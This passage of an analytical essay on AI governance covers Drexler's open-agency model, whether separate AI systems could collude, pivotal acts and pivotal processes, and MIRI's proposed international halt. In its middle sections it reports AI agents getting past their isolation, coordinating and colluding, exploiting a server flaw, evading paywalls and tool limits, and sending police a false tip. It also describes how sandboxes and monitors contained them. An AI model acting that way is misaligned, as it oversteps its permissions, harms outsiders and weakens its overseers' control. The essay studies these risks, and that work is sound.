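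Drexler thinks large projects have this structure because the work requires it. A firm that merged its planning, strategic decisions, project management and auditing into one opaque process would give up a great deal for an apparent gain in simplicity. He objects to the "unitary agent" of the older discussions, which both plans and acts to achieve its own goals, but not to using a single agent to play a board game or drive a car.

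| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Lie inside the agent, and by default include gaining power | Come from people, as prompts |
| Plans | May be unreadable and in effect secret | Pass openly from the systems that write them to critics and people |
| Correction | The agent may defend its goals, and people may have only one chance to set them | People keep revising goals and plans |
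| Power-seeking | An open-ended goal may favour secret plans to gain power | Each task has a limited budget and deadline |

The plans have to be explicit because usually one system writes a plan and a different system carries it out. Drexler adds, with caveats, that people may be able to read the plans too.

Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that large, "arbitrarily-capable models" could fill any or all of them. A more intelligent planner would write better plans, and a more intelligent critic would find more of their faults. Systems that usually do roughly what people intend could be enough, because those in other roles could catch an error made in one.

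A reader of the post asked what Drexler's model added to giving an organisation good AI tools. It may not add much, but Drexler could accept that, since he presents the model as a larger version of how people already use AI. The same reader's harder objection was that the whole agency may come under pressure to obtain a bigger budget, even if every component is mostly well behaved. Human departments also have limited tasks and annual budgets, and many still grow.

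### Could the separate systems conspire?

A superintelligent planner and a superintelligent critic might agree to deceive the managers. Drexler argued in 2019 that such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. His 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains why. To collude, systems must cooperate towards a shared improper goal. The builders of an agency can make this harder by training the systems differently, restricting their communication and setting them to work against one another as competitors, critics and monitors. The results could then be trustworthy even if no single component was.

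Another reader of the 2023 post defended the idea by comparing the systems to prisoners questioned separately. Each system answers alongside ten or twenty others it has had no contact with. The reader argued that a false answer will disagree with the others and leave a record, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it lying.

The comparison fails if the prisoners are copies of one another. A company can save money by using one model in every role, but the critic may then share the planner's blind spots and any bad aims it acquired in training. Restrictions on communication can also fail. The evaluation organisation METR investigated an incident in which AI agents got around their intended isolation and coordinated on a large scale (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent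 systems* (2026) also reports collusion among some of the company's Claude agents. The word "easily" therefore looks too strong, at least for systems that resemble each other.

### Why rival powers might hold back

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* also discusses relations between the people who control the AI. Drexler treats intelligence as a resource that provides "implementation capacity", his term for the ability to design, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. He argues that a huge increase in this capacity would give rival powers less reason to risk seeking domination.

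His argument assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. Suppose that two powers could cooperate and each have half of an economy a thousand times as large as today's. One of them considers a bid for 90% of it, knowing that failure would leave it with half of today's economy. If today's economy counts as 1 and p is the chance of success, the bid is worth making only if

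p × ln 900 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > ln 500,

which requires p to be above 92%. Drexler adds that no power could justifiably be that confident. Nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret, or how a conflict between AI systems would go, and he expects this ignorance to last until it is too late to change course.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that value rises with the logarithm of resources. For a power that values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, as the indifferent AI that Yudkowsky described does, a chance of about 56% would be enough. Drexler's argument may therefore restrain governments whose citizens have more than they can use, but not an agent that always wants more.

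Drexler acknowledges that wealth doesn't provide security, and a state may race only because it fears what its rival will do. He proposes that states use their new capacity to quickly deploy enough defences to make attack pointless, and let others verify that these are purely defensive. Under what he calls "structured transparency", states could reveal particular facts while protecting other secrets, for example through automated redaction, filters on queries, or access that several parties must approve. Analysts can work out the details without the agreement of today's leaders and while official policy stays competitive, so that an alternative is ready if leaders lose faith in the race.

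Drexler had Claude summarise the core of his earlier articles, then steered and edited the result. A critic on the LessWrong page *how and why to read drexler on ai* complained about the prose line by line, but also raised one substantive objection. Drexler had written that optimisation means minimising the use of resources, not maximising it. The critic called this flatly false because a salesman, for instance, wants to sell as many goods as possible. "Sell as much as you can" is an ordinary commercial instruction with no natural end, so a service given it is bounded only if the client sets a limit, and many clients will prefer not to.

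### Whether customers will pay for agents anyway

Gwern Branwen had made the commercial objection in 2016, in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A "tool AI" only informs people, who then decide and act, while an "agent AI" acts on its own. Gwern argued that agents would win in the market for two reasons. First, customers usually want something done, and a system that waits for human approval at each step will do it more slowly and at greater cost. Second, agency makes a system better at thinking, so even a developer who wanted only a good tool would have reason to build an agent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database will learn more than one that only receives what people give it.

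Drexler concedes much of this. He writes that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and the services he imagines include developing agents for particular tasks. But he doubts that people will want agents that transform themselves and pursue open-ended goals, because any technology good enough to build one could more easily provide open-ended services, including creating new services on request. He concludes that the incentive to build these risky agents is "remarkably small".

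Competition might still force people to hand over decisions to AI. Drexler distinguishes between tactics and strategy. In a market or on a battlefield, reaction time can decide the result, so commanders may well give AI control of tactics despite the risks. Strategic decisions allow more time and carry higher stakes. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also offer people excellent options to judge for themselves, and Drexler expects senior decision-makers to want to keep their authority.

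Gwern's argument and Drexler's reply both seem sound for the agents they consider, which differ in scope. But an agent's scope can grow gradually. A manager who has safely given a system a day's work may next give it a month's, and then a department to run. Each step saves on supervision, and no step marks the point where a large task becomes an open-ended one. Drexler shows that nobody has to go that far, but he says less about what would stop a firm whose competitors were already doing so.

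### Speed against a hostile agent

In the comments on the 2023 post, a reader asked whether an agency that included people could act fast enough to defeat a hostile AI. Another reader, answering on Drexler's behalf, said it could run in real time. The second reader said that models trained to predict human preferences would evaluate the plans, and that groups of ten to twenty systems would check each other's output, which would multiply hardware costs by ten to twenty. This reader also said customers would pay the extra cost wherever they were liable for damage a rogue system might do.

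This answer gains speed by predicting what people would choose instead of letting them choose, which gives up much of what made the arrangement attractive. If people keep the choice, the earlier formula applies. An agency that spent 1% of its original working time on human review can speed up at most a hundredfold, whereas a hostile agent that consults nobody does not have this limit.

Drexler's own answer is to keep people out of the steps they would slow down. Basic research sets the pace of progress, and he thinks it can be safe with relatively little human guidance, because new algorithms and training methods do nothing until somebody applies them. Applications need much more guidance, but providing it is part of the work, since a developer has to find out what the client wants. A government could similarly choose its defensive strategy in advance and leave the quick responses to machines.

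He also relies on superintelligent services coming before superintelligent agents. In that case, a well-prepared world can use the services to strengthen its security before it faces a hostile agent. The extra hardware would then matter less, since the defenders would presumably own most of the world's computers. The reply fails if someone builds a dangerous agent early, or if the world has the means to prepare and doesn't use them.

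### Policing without a world ruler

Services that can build anything on request can also build weapons and dangerous agents. Drexler lists this among the risks of his own model, and says the model leaves open what people might choose to do with such capabilities. He also sees substantial reason to think that affordable, widely available hardware could already support superintelligent work. If he is right, inspectors couldn't find every dangerous project by watching a few large data centres.

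In the 2023 post, he sets a demanding standard for safety. People must deploy systems that together "make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve". He says this doesn't require a world-dominating AI agent but may require "a degree of human coordination ...". An arrangement strong enough to meet the standard everywhere, and to stop anyone from leaving, would be close to a singleton, even without an AI in charge.

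Drexler proposes structured transparency, under which rival states could watch one another and rely on their defences, with no authority above them. But this would restrain a small group with a powerful system only if every state reliably policed its own territory, and a single state that failed to do so might endanger the rest. This objection doesn't restore the case for a ruling AI, but it means CAIS leaves much of the political problem unsolved.

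Some people would still rather face that problem than accept a machine as guardian. One reader of the 2023 post preferred open agencies to autonomous agents. This reader argued that even a successfully aligned sovereign would be so much more powerful than humanity that people would keep their autonomy only through its goodwill. Another person replied that a sovereign aligned with people's wishes would not disempower anyone who minded. The first reader said that such beings belonged more to theology than to technology, and doubted that "aligned sovereign" was a consistent idea.

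### The forecast against the practice of 2026

Drexler meant CAIS both as a description of where AI development was heading and as advice on how to keep it safe. If developers did something else, that would prove the description wrong but not the advice. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he judged that the description was holding up, because systems made of many components had become dominant and the new "agentic" products mostly organised work on particular tasks.

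A mathematical project at Anthropic lends considerable support to his view. In September 2026 the company published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the proof in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which split each statement into smaller ones and tracked which ones still needed a proof. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

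*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt without the platform or the researcher. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. Anthropic supplied 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, as well as a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The team finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens (the small units of text a model produces) as the first attempt. Its proof was a seventh as long.

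This was a bounded job, with separate workspaces, written records and a check that did not depend on the agents' honesty. A thousand highly capable systems completed it and showed no sign of needing a goal beyond it. But the project departed from an open agency. People set the 60 statements beforehand, but an AI then planned and assigned the work, making choices that people should have made. All the agents also ran the same model. The second team was about nine times as fast as the first. The researcher's absence may explain little of this, because the second team also had many more agents and a newer model, but the result at least fits Gwern's view that developers will find reasons to leave people out.

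Mathematics also suits the arrangement unusually well, because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof however persuasively someone argues for it. The critics of a factory plan have no test this reliable, and must predict what will happen to the ground, suppliers and prices.

Agents on the open internet have behaved less well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some used link shorteners to get past the limits of their web-fetching tool. In another case, Anthropic had set the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide,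 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

These cases are evidence against assuming that a system given a limited task will use only limited means. Drexler argues that natural intelligence comes with a drive for self-preservation because organisms without one left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. That may well be why none of the reported actions looks like an attempt to survive or gain power. But a model selected for finishing tasks can also learn to treat a restriction as another obstacle, and an open agency depends on restrictions such as fees and access limits.

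Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, and Drexler had predicted plenty of experience with misbehaviour that was troublesome but not catastrophic. His model also includes separate monitors to catch misbehaviour, but here they worked slowly. Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents*, a Ukrainian-language news article, that the company found the problems during a review that began in July. According to the article, Anthropic considered its alignment training not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could control its agents.

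The thousand agents that proved Fermat's theorem worked under that kind of isolation. Each ran in a sandbox with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor later reviewed what the team had done. Anthropic used several safeguards because it thought no single one could contain a team of agents. A system that orders steel and hires contractors has to deal with the outside world, so it can't work under the strictest of these safeguards.

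## Planning to take control is itself dangerous

Drexler's AI services would let people have superintelligence without a ruler, but a company or government could still use them to take control. Some people who worry about AI have argued that a careful developer should do something close to that, by using the first powerful and safe system to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Their critics reply that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out.

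### Hanson's warning about total war

Hanson made this objection on 29 November 2008 in "Total Tech Wars", a post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted with their debate. Yudkowsky had just imagined a state that gets working brain emulations one day before its rivals. In his scenario, the emulated researchers might be running at a million times human speed within hours, and the state could safely share its method only if it trusted every partner not to keep a technique secret. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project in private hands. He added that a state with a loyal population of emulations could disarm the world's dictatorships.

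Hanson replied that people can see any new technology this way. Every technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest. People can treat any contest as a total war if they believe that the other side will accept only complete victory and that one side's gain is the other's loss. They will then refuse to cooperate, suppress disagreement at home and put everything into winning, and their opponents may have to do the same. Hanson concluded that "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". There may be no shooting at first, since a group may do best to grow quietly and turn its wealth into weapons at the end.

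Big technical changes also make the winner harder to predict, which gives hope to whoever is behind and frightens whoever is ahead. Hanson accepted that brain emulation could be such a change, but thought its size would depend on timing. If scientists learned to scan and model brains while computers were still expensive, emulated workers would replace human ones gradually as computing costs fell. If the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers were already cheap, one group could suddenly become enormously rich. Even then, it would matter whether the group saw itself as a firm earning profits for shareholders or as one side in a war. Hanson therefore asked people not to discuss a technology in ways that others could reasonably take as evidence of hostile plans, and not to read too much into what others said. He also thought governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being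 first, and have wasted a lot of money on races they believed they had to win.

Yudkowsky answered with his comparison of technologies to smooth ground, steep slopes and cliffs. He thought beliefs could create the race only on a steep slope, where people who expect secrecy keep secrets themselves, which lets somebody pull ahead. At a cliff, a participant might even leave a sharing agreement, keep reading what the others publish, and take over with its private discoveries. He considered AI a cliff, so he thought the danger existed whether or not anyone talked about it.

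This reply deals with whether somebody will be able to take over, but Hanson was also concerned with how people behave beforehand. Even near a cliff, developers who expect a war may skip safety tests or attack early, and a group that wrongly believes there is a cliff can still start a fight. Hanson compared such a group to a person who sets out to squash an ant and greatly underestimates what the ant can do in return.

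Yudkowsky, who rejected the talk of war, asked what Hanson would do if a sudden local jump in capability turned out to be possible. Hanson answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky thought it would be better to look for a way to avoid the war. He mentioned one possibility, without endorsing it: regulation to slow AI in favour of enhancing human intelligence.

### Why some people wanted a pivotal act

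A *pivotal act* is a single large action, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explained why he thought such an act was necessary. The piece is a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, will kill everyone.

The argument begins with a time limit. GPUs, the processors that developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

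Yudkowsky argued that a developer can't solve the problem by building only weak, harmless systems. He said that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Whoever has the first powerful system must therefore use it for a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop other developers from building a dangerous one. His usual example was "burn all GPUs", which would take nanomachines able to find and destroy the chips wherever they were. He didn't advocate this, partly because making such machines safe in so complicated a world would be needlessly hard. He used it as a slight overestimate of the power required, because he thought the public wouldn't consider any of the known pivotal acts as policy.

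Yudkowsky also argued that there are no *weak* pivotal acts. If a weak, safe AI could perform one, people could probably do it already without AI. An AI that can do what people cannot will also be able to kill them, so its designers must make sure that it doesn't. They cannot practise, because other people would notice the first failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky would have accepted a system that completed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought developers were not on course to build even that.

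Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act shows at most that the world needs one. It gives no reason to think that anyone can perform one safely, and most of *AGI Ruin* gives reasons to think that nobody can.

Some readers of the debate also doubted that a company could carry out a pivotal act quickly enough to keep it secret. One of them, an engineer, pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Its makers knew exactly which machines they were attacking and apparently had the resources of two states, yet by one estimate they destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach every rival, including those with disconnected networks and spare computers in storage. Nanomachines would need new factories, and ordinary chips for the factory equipment took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the shortage of the early 2020s. In *AGI Ruin*,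 Yudkowsky imagines a shortcut in which an AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a tiny factory. If this worked, it would mostly remove the delays the engineer described, but otherwise the developer would have to hide a huge industrial project from its own government for months or years.

### What Critch accepts and what he rejects

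Critch published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in April 2022, shortly before *AGI Ruin*. He had heard dozens of people argue for pivotal acts, and at least a dozen had assured him they were serious. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy every other project's hardware.

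Critch accepted both premises but wanted to change "the group allows" to "the world allows". With that change, the argument no longer assumes that only the first group can stop the rest. Somebody must still prevent the dangerous projects, but it doesn't follow that a company must do it alone or use an AGI to do it.

Critch proposed that developers persuade outsiders instead. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to neutral but influential people who had not believed such things were possible or worrying, and who can then help bring in regulation. The company would not have to do everything by force at the last minute.

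Critch used "force" to mean violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to, even without violence. He described how an organisation that adopted the plan might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to break their chips, or generate a media campaign to have them closed down by legal means. He thought it would need staff who could tolerate such hostility towards the rest of the world. He expected these people to find it hard to collaborate honestly with other institutions, and those institutions to stop wanting to work with them.

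Relations among the staff would suffer too. As the organisation grew, its members would know each other less well, and some would leave for other employers. A new recruit who questioned the plan might look like a future traitor. If the organisation got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence. They would be most likely to act rashly when a mistake could do the most damage. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch added that the plan should worry the organisation's own chief executive, because employees who would sabotage other companies for the greater good might also walk out with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

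This makes it harder to keep a secret project united than Bostrom's argument about conquest suggests. Bostrom thought a unified artificial agent might escape the mutual suspicion that holds human conspirators back, but people have to build that agent first, and a plan to overpower everyone else gives them more reason to suspect each other.

Critch expected the plan to frighten people outside the organisation too. Competitors would learn from departing employees and other leaks that it was willing to invade their property. They would want to get there first, both to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about safety. They might also fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Fear and haste would lead them to take more risks. This is Hanson's self-fulfilling war on the scale of an industry, and it can begin even if no pivotal act is technically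 possible. Critch was predicting this without a failed example, because he believed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had not adopted such plans.

Critch agreed that humanity should develop ways to shut down hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion. People might need them if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation built one unsafely, and damaging only the hardware would be much better than bombing a city. He called this Idea A, for "alright", and distinguished it from Idea B, for "bad", which was that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons. A developer that let its AGI carry out or even design the attack would be relying on a system that might be deceiving it, and its rivals would have all the reasons for fear just described.

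### From one act to many

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quoted the passage on weak pivotal acts from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and agreed that nothing powerful enough to stop every other AGI would be weak enough to be safe. He thought this was a good reason not to let any single person, institution or AI attempt a pivotal act.

He still wanted humanity to change course, but through a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions bring about the change by smaller acts. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this on the world, but a pivotal process if the same result came about because some companies designed the emitters,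 others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory.

Critch thought the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, because nobody would need to recruit a laboratory full of people prepared to act like villains, and the participants wouldn't constantly alarm everyone else. He admitted that it would involve many coordination problems and didn't predict that humanity would solve them.

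### Who would do it, and in time?

One reader of Critch's first post replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader said that most people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most institutions don't. Saying that the job belongs to the United Nations does little good if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. The reader agreed with Critch about the dangers of advocating unilateral force, but thought its advocates were much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions rather than logically mistaken. Yudkowsky thought that Critch's Idea A was obviously impossible, and challenged him to get a ban on "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because he thought that should be vastly simpler.

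Another reader argued that a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. A person who could build an aligned AI of unlimited power in a basement would need no allies, and a government that already controlled the world would need no AI, but any realistic plan requires some of both. This reader thought that a shock such as a pandemic or a surprising new model can change politicians' priorities, though it does not make them wiser. In 2020, people who had already prepared a vaccine factory and met the regulators would have got much further than people who were just starting. Critch liked this way of putting it, but it also points to a gap in his proposal, since demonstrating a new capability helps only if somebody has a policy ready for officials to adopt.

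Demonstrations could also backfire. An official who learns that a company has a startling new capability may want to regulate it or to own it. Shulman's remark about nationalisation suggests that officials would want ownership, and Critch's proposal gives little reason to expect them to prefer regulation. "Neutral" outsiders may not stay neutral once they see what the technology can do for their side.

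Yudkowsky's main complaint about *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* was that it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He suspected that a full answer would describe a global dictatorship, perhaps with drones to kill political leaders who resisted. Leaving out such details can make a proposal sound less frightening, and he had talked about burning GPUs in order to be honest that such plans are frightening.

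One reader noted that a device able to send a destructive pulse at short notice might amount to a missile with a small warhead. A false alarm could then cause a system in the United States to fire one at China or Russia. Another reader doubted that the detectors could be reliable. If they responded to the slightest suspicion, they would shut down nearly every computer, and if they waited for strong evidence, a clever AI could avoid setting them off. Even a precise detector might miss new kinds of AI if engineers never updated it, and if they did, an AI could attack it through the people and software that supplied the updates. Human review of each alarm would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch, but it couldn't help with an AI that set off no alarm.

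These criticisms weaken Critch's example, but they don't show that an immune system run by one company would work better. That company would face the same detection problems, and every government would also oppose it. Yudkowsky's demand for detail applies to his own side too. He used "burn all GPUs" as a stand-in, said he would not do it, and didn't describe in *AGI Ruin* what he would do instead. Neither side had a plan detailed enough to compare with the other's.

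### What counts as pivotal

Some of the argument was about the term "pivotal act". In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complained that most people had learned the term from context and were stretching its meaning. Yudkowsky had defined pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Small improvements do not qualify. Delaying AGI for a few years qualifies only if somebody also has a plan to use those years to achieve lasting safety.

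The definition of a pivotal act is strict about results but doesn't mention force. One of the original examples was an AI that makes working copies of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times human speed. In one week, each copy would have about 190 years to work on AI safety. This need not damage anyone's property, so Critch's complaints about sabotage would not apply, and critics who call every pivotal act an attack are using the word too broadly. But the example might still frighten people. Shulman had described a similar group of fast, loyal researchers as a route to world domination, and other governments could not easily tell whether a secret group was working on safety or domination.

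Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. Even if humanity had only a 10% chance of needing one to survive, he argued, people who had spent years treating the idea as villainous would be unprepared in the cases where it mattered. He also worried that a plan with many participants would be hard to check for mistakes, since the surrounding arrangements could obscure its essential step.

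Bensinger pointed out that when Critch calls a process "safer", he could mean that the process is less likely to *cause* a disaster, or that a disaster is less likely to *follow*. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that bad tests might do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, an AGI project that waits for many institutions to agree may reduce its own chance of destroying the world but give a reckless competitor time to do so. Bensinger expected cautious projects to be slower than reckless ones anyway, and didn't want to delay them further for anything that wasn't essential to safety.

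This is a strong reply if the careful project has a safe system and only months to use it. But the people in charge may be wrong about its safety. Believing that time is running out would make them more willing to trust it, which is the rashness Critch feared. Bensinger accepted part of this point, and thought people should study such acts for decades rather than rush into one. Open study might reduce the risk of a blunder inside the project, but it would also reveal the intention to everyone outside.

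Another reader thought that a project's original intentions hardly mattered, because an organisation with an aligned AGI could ask it what to do. The AGI would dissuade the staff from a foolish takeover and persuade them to carry out a necessary one. This argument doesn't address the years before the AGI exists, when competitors can judge the organisation only by its plans. It also assumes that the staff can recognise good advice, even though they may have misaligned the system giving it.

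### Can small changes be enough?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that talk of pivotal acts led people to overlook gradual change, such as a process that each year makes 20% of AI developers take safety seriously. He drew a comparison with nuclear power, where commandos could in principle have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but engineers make reactors safe mostly by adding many layers of protection. Kulveit gave a planned pivotal act about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance.

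Some invented numbers show how two informed people can disagree so much. Suppose that 50 reckless developers could each build a catastrophic AI, and that every year a fifth of those remaining become careful. After ten years, about five are left. If p is the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year, and n is their number, then the yearly chance of a catastrophe is

R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

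If p is 0.1%, the gradual process reduces R from about 5% to 0.5%. If p is 10%, R falls from over 99% to 41%, which still leaves little hope of surviving another decade. Even the first case assumes that the world survives the ten years in between.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger think that p is high, so nearly all progress is wasted until somebody deals with the last reckless developer. Kulveit is more optimistic, and expects developers to have growing commercial reasons to make their systems reliable. One of Critch's readers questioned the second premise of the original argument for similar reasons. The reader suggested that the leading safe project could protect people with vaccines, deterrence and help with making agreements. That might work if defence can keep up with attack, but the reader conceded that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

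A process could also remove the last reckless developers, but only if it had some way to compel them. Another voluntary commitment will not persuade a state that still refuses to join after all the others have, so the many small acts may have to end in a large, forceful one. Critch's distinction still matters even if both approaches require force, because many governments acting under a public agreement would probably frighten people less than one company acting in secret.

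### An internationally enforced halt

MIRI now wants governments to stop the race before anyone has a superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance team prefers that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later use it for a coordinated halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose, which would postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades.

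Under the draft, inspectors must approve and monitor any AI training run above 10²² operations, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. These limits are strict, since by one estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. States would also move every cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the illegal level, but one of 1,000 would need only a month. The limits therefore depend on finding the larger clusters, for which the draft relies on supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and national intelligence agencies.

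Better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computation, so the treaty also restricts research on more efficient training and faster AI chips. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that holding back would only gain time unless hardware and software both stopped improving everywhere. He wrote as if such a halt were unachievable, but his own institute now proposes one.

The plan has much in common with a pivotal process. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would start tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs, and test ways to verify limits before signing anything binding. Other countries would join later. The plan wouldn't require a superintelligence, and every participant could see what the others had agreed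 to. It also gives outsiders a detailed policy to adopt, which Critch's posts did not.

It also answers Yudkowsky's questions about the emitters. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would govern by unanimous agreement, and a technical body would carry out inspections. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the facility with cyber weapons or military force. They would have to minimise harm to others, explain the attack publicly and stop when the dangerous work stopped, and the Council would review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. This is close to Critch's Idea A, except that states rather than AI companies would hold the means of destruction.

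In other ways the halt resembles a single act. Two governments could each veto any important decision, whereas Critch imagined a process spread over many institutions. A partial halt would also achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. MIRI has since argued that the halt could work without every country if the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. Abecassis describes the members as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

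Such a coalition would have some of the powers of a singleton, though only over AI. A member could withdraw after giving twelve months' notice, but during that year the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

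Hanson's warning about beliefs applies to this plan too, though in a different way. In a total tech war, each side thinks it can win and must not let the other win first. MIRI wants both governments to believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill the winner as well. If both believed this, neither would expect to gain by racing, and each would have reason to let the other inspect its data centres. But a government that learns how much is at stake and still thinks its own scientists could keep control has more reason to build in secret. In their July 2026 version of the plan, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

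## One system that answers to many people

An international halt would only postpone the question of whom a superintelligence should serve. Much of the fear of a single ruling AI is about the people who would control it, but in principle the system could act for everybody. A *principal* is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. A singleton could have anywhere from one principal to eight billion, and millions of AI systems would share a single principal if one company owned them all.

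Critch and David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, label these cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) with the number of human parties first and the number of AI systems second. A party can be a person or an institution united enough for an AI to treat as a single unit.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One principal | *Single/single*: a dictator's superintelligence | *Single/multi*: a company that runs thousands of agents |
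| Many principals | *Multi/single*: a superintelligence that rival states own together | *Multi/multi*: many states and firms, each with its own AI |

In 2020 most technical research on catastrophic risk dealt with the single/single case, in which one AI system answers to one stakeholder. Critch and Krueger argued that a powerful system would not stay in that situation for long. Outsiders would demand a share of control. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had doubted they would succeed and so never settled the question. The creators could also sell copies, and other laboratories would try to build their own systems once they saw what was possible.

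A project with a decisive strategic advantage could shut down its imitators and refuse to sell copies. But even if Bostrom's forecast is right, the project's own members could still disagree about whose values the system should follow. That question would be harder to reopen after the system had taken control.

Critch and Krueger left open whether ordinary politics could handle the problem. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing automated trading programs helped cause the "flash crash" of the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger thought it wise to work out technical arrangements for many parties before anyone urgently needed them.

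### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should follow an improved version of everyone's values. It would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV).

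Yudkowsky explained the idea using the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as Fred's volition, because Fred also wants to be a better person.

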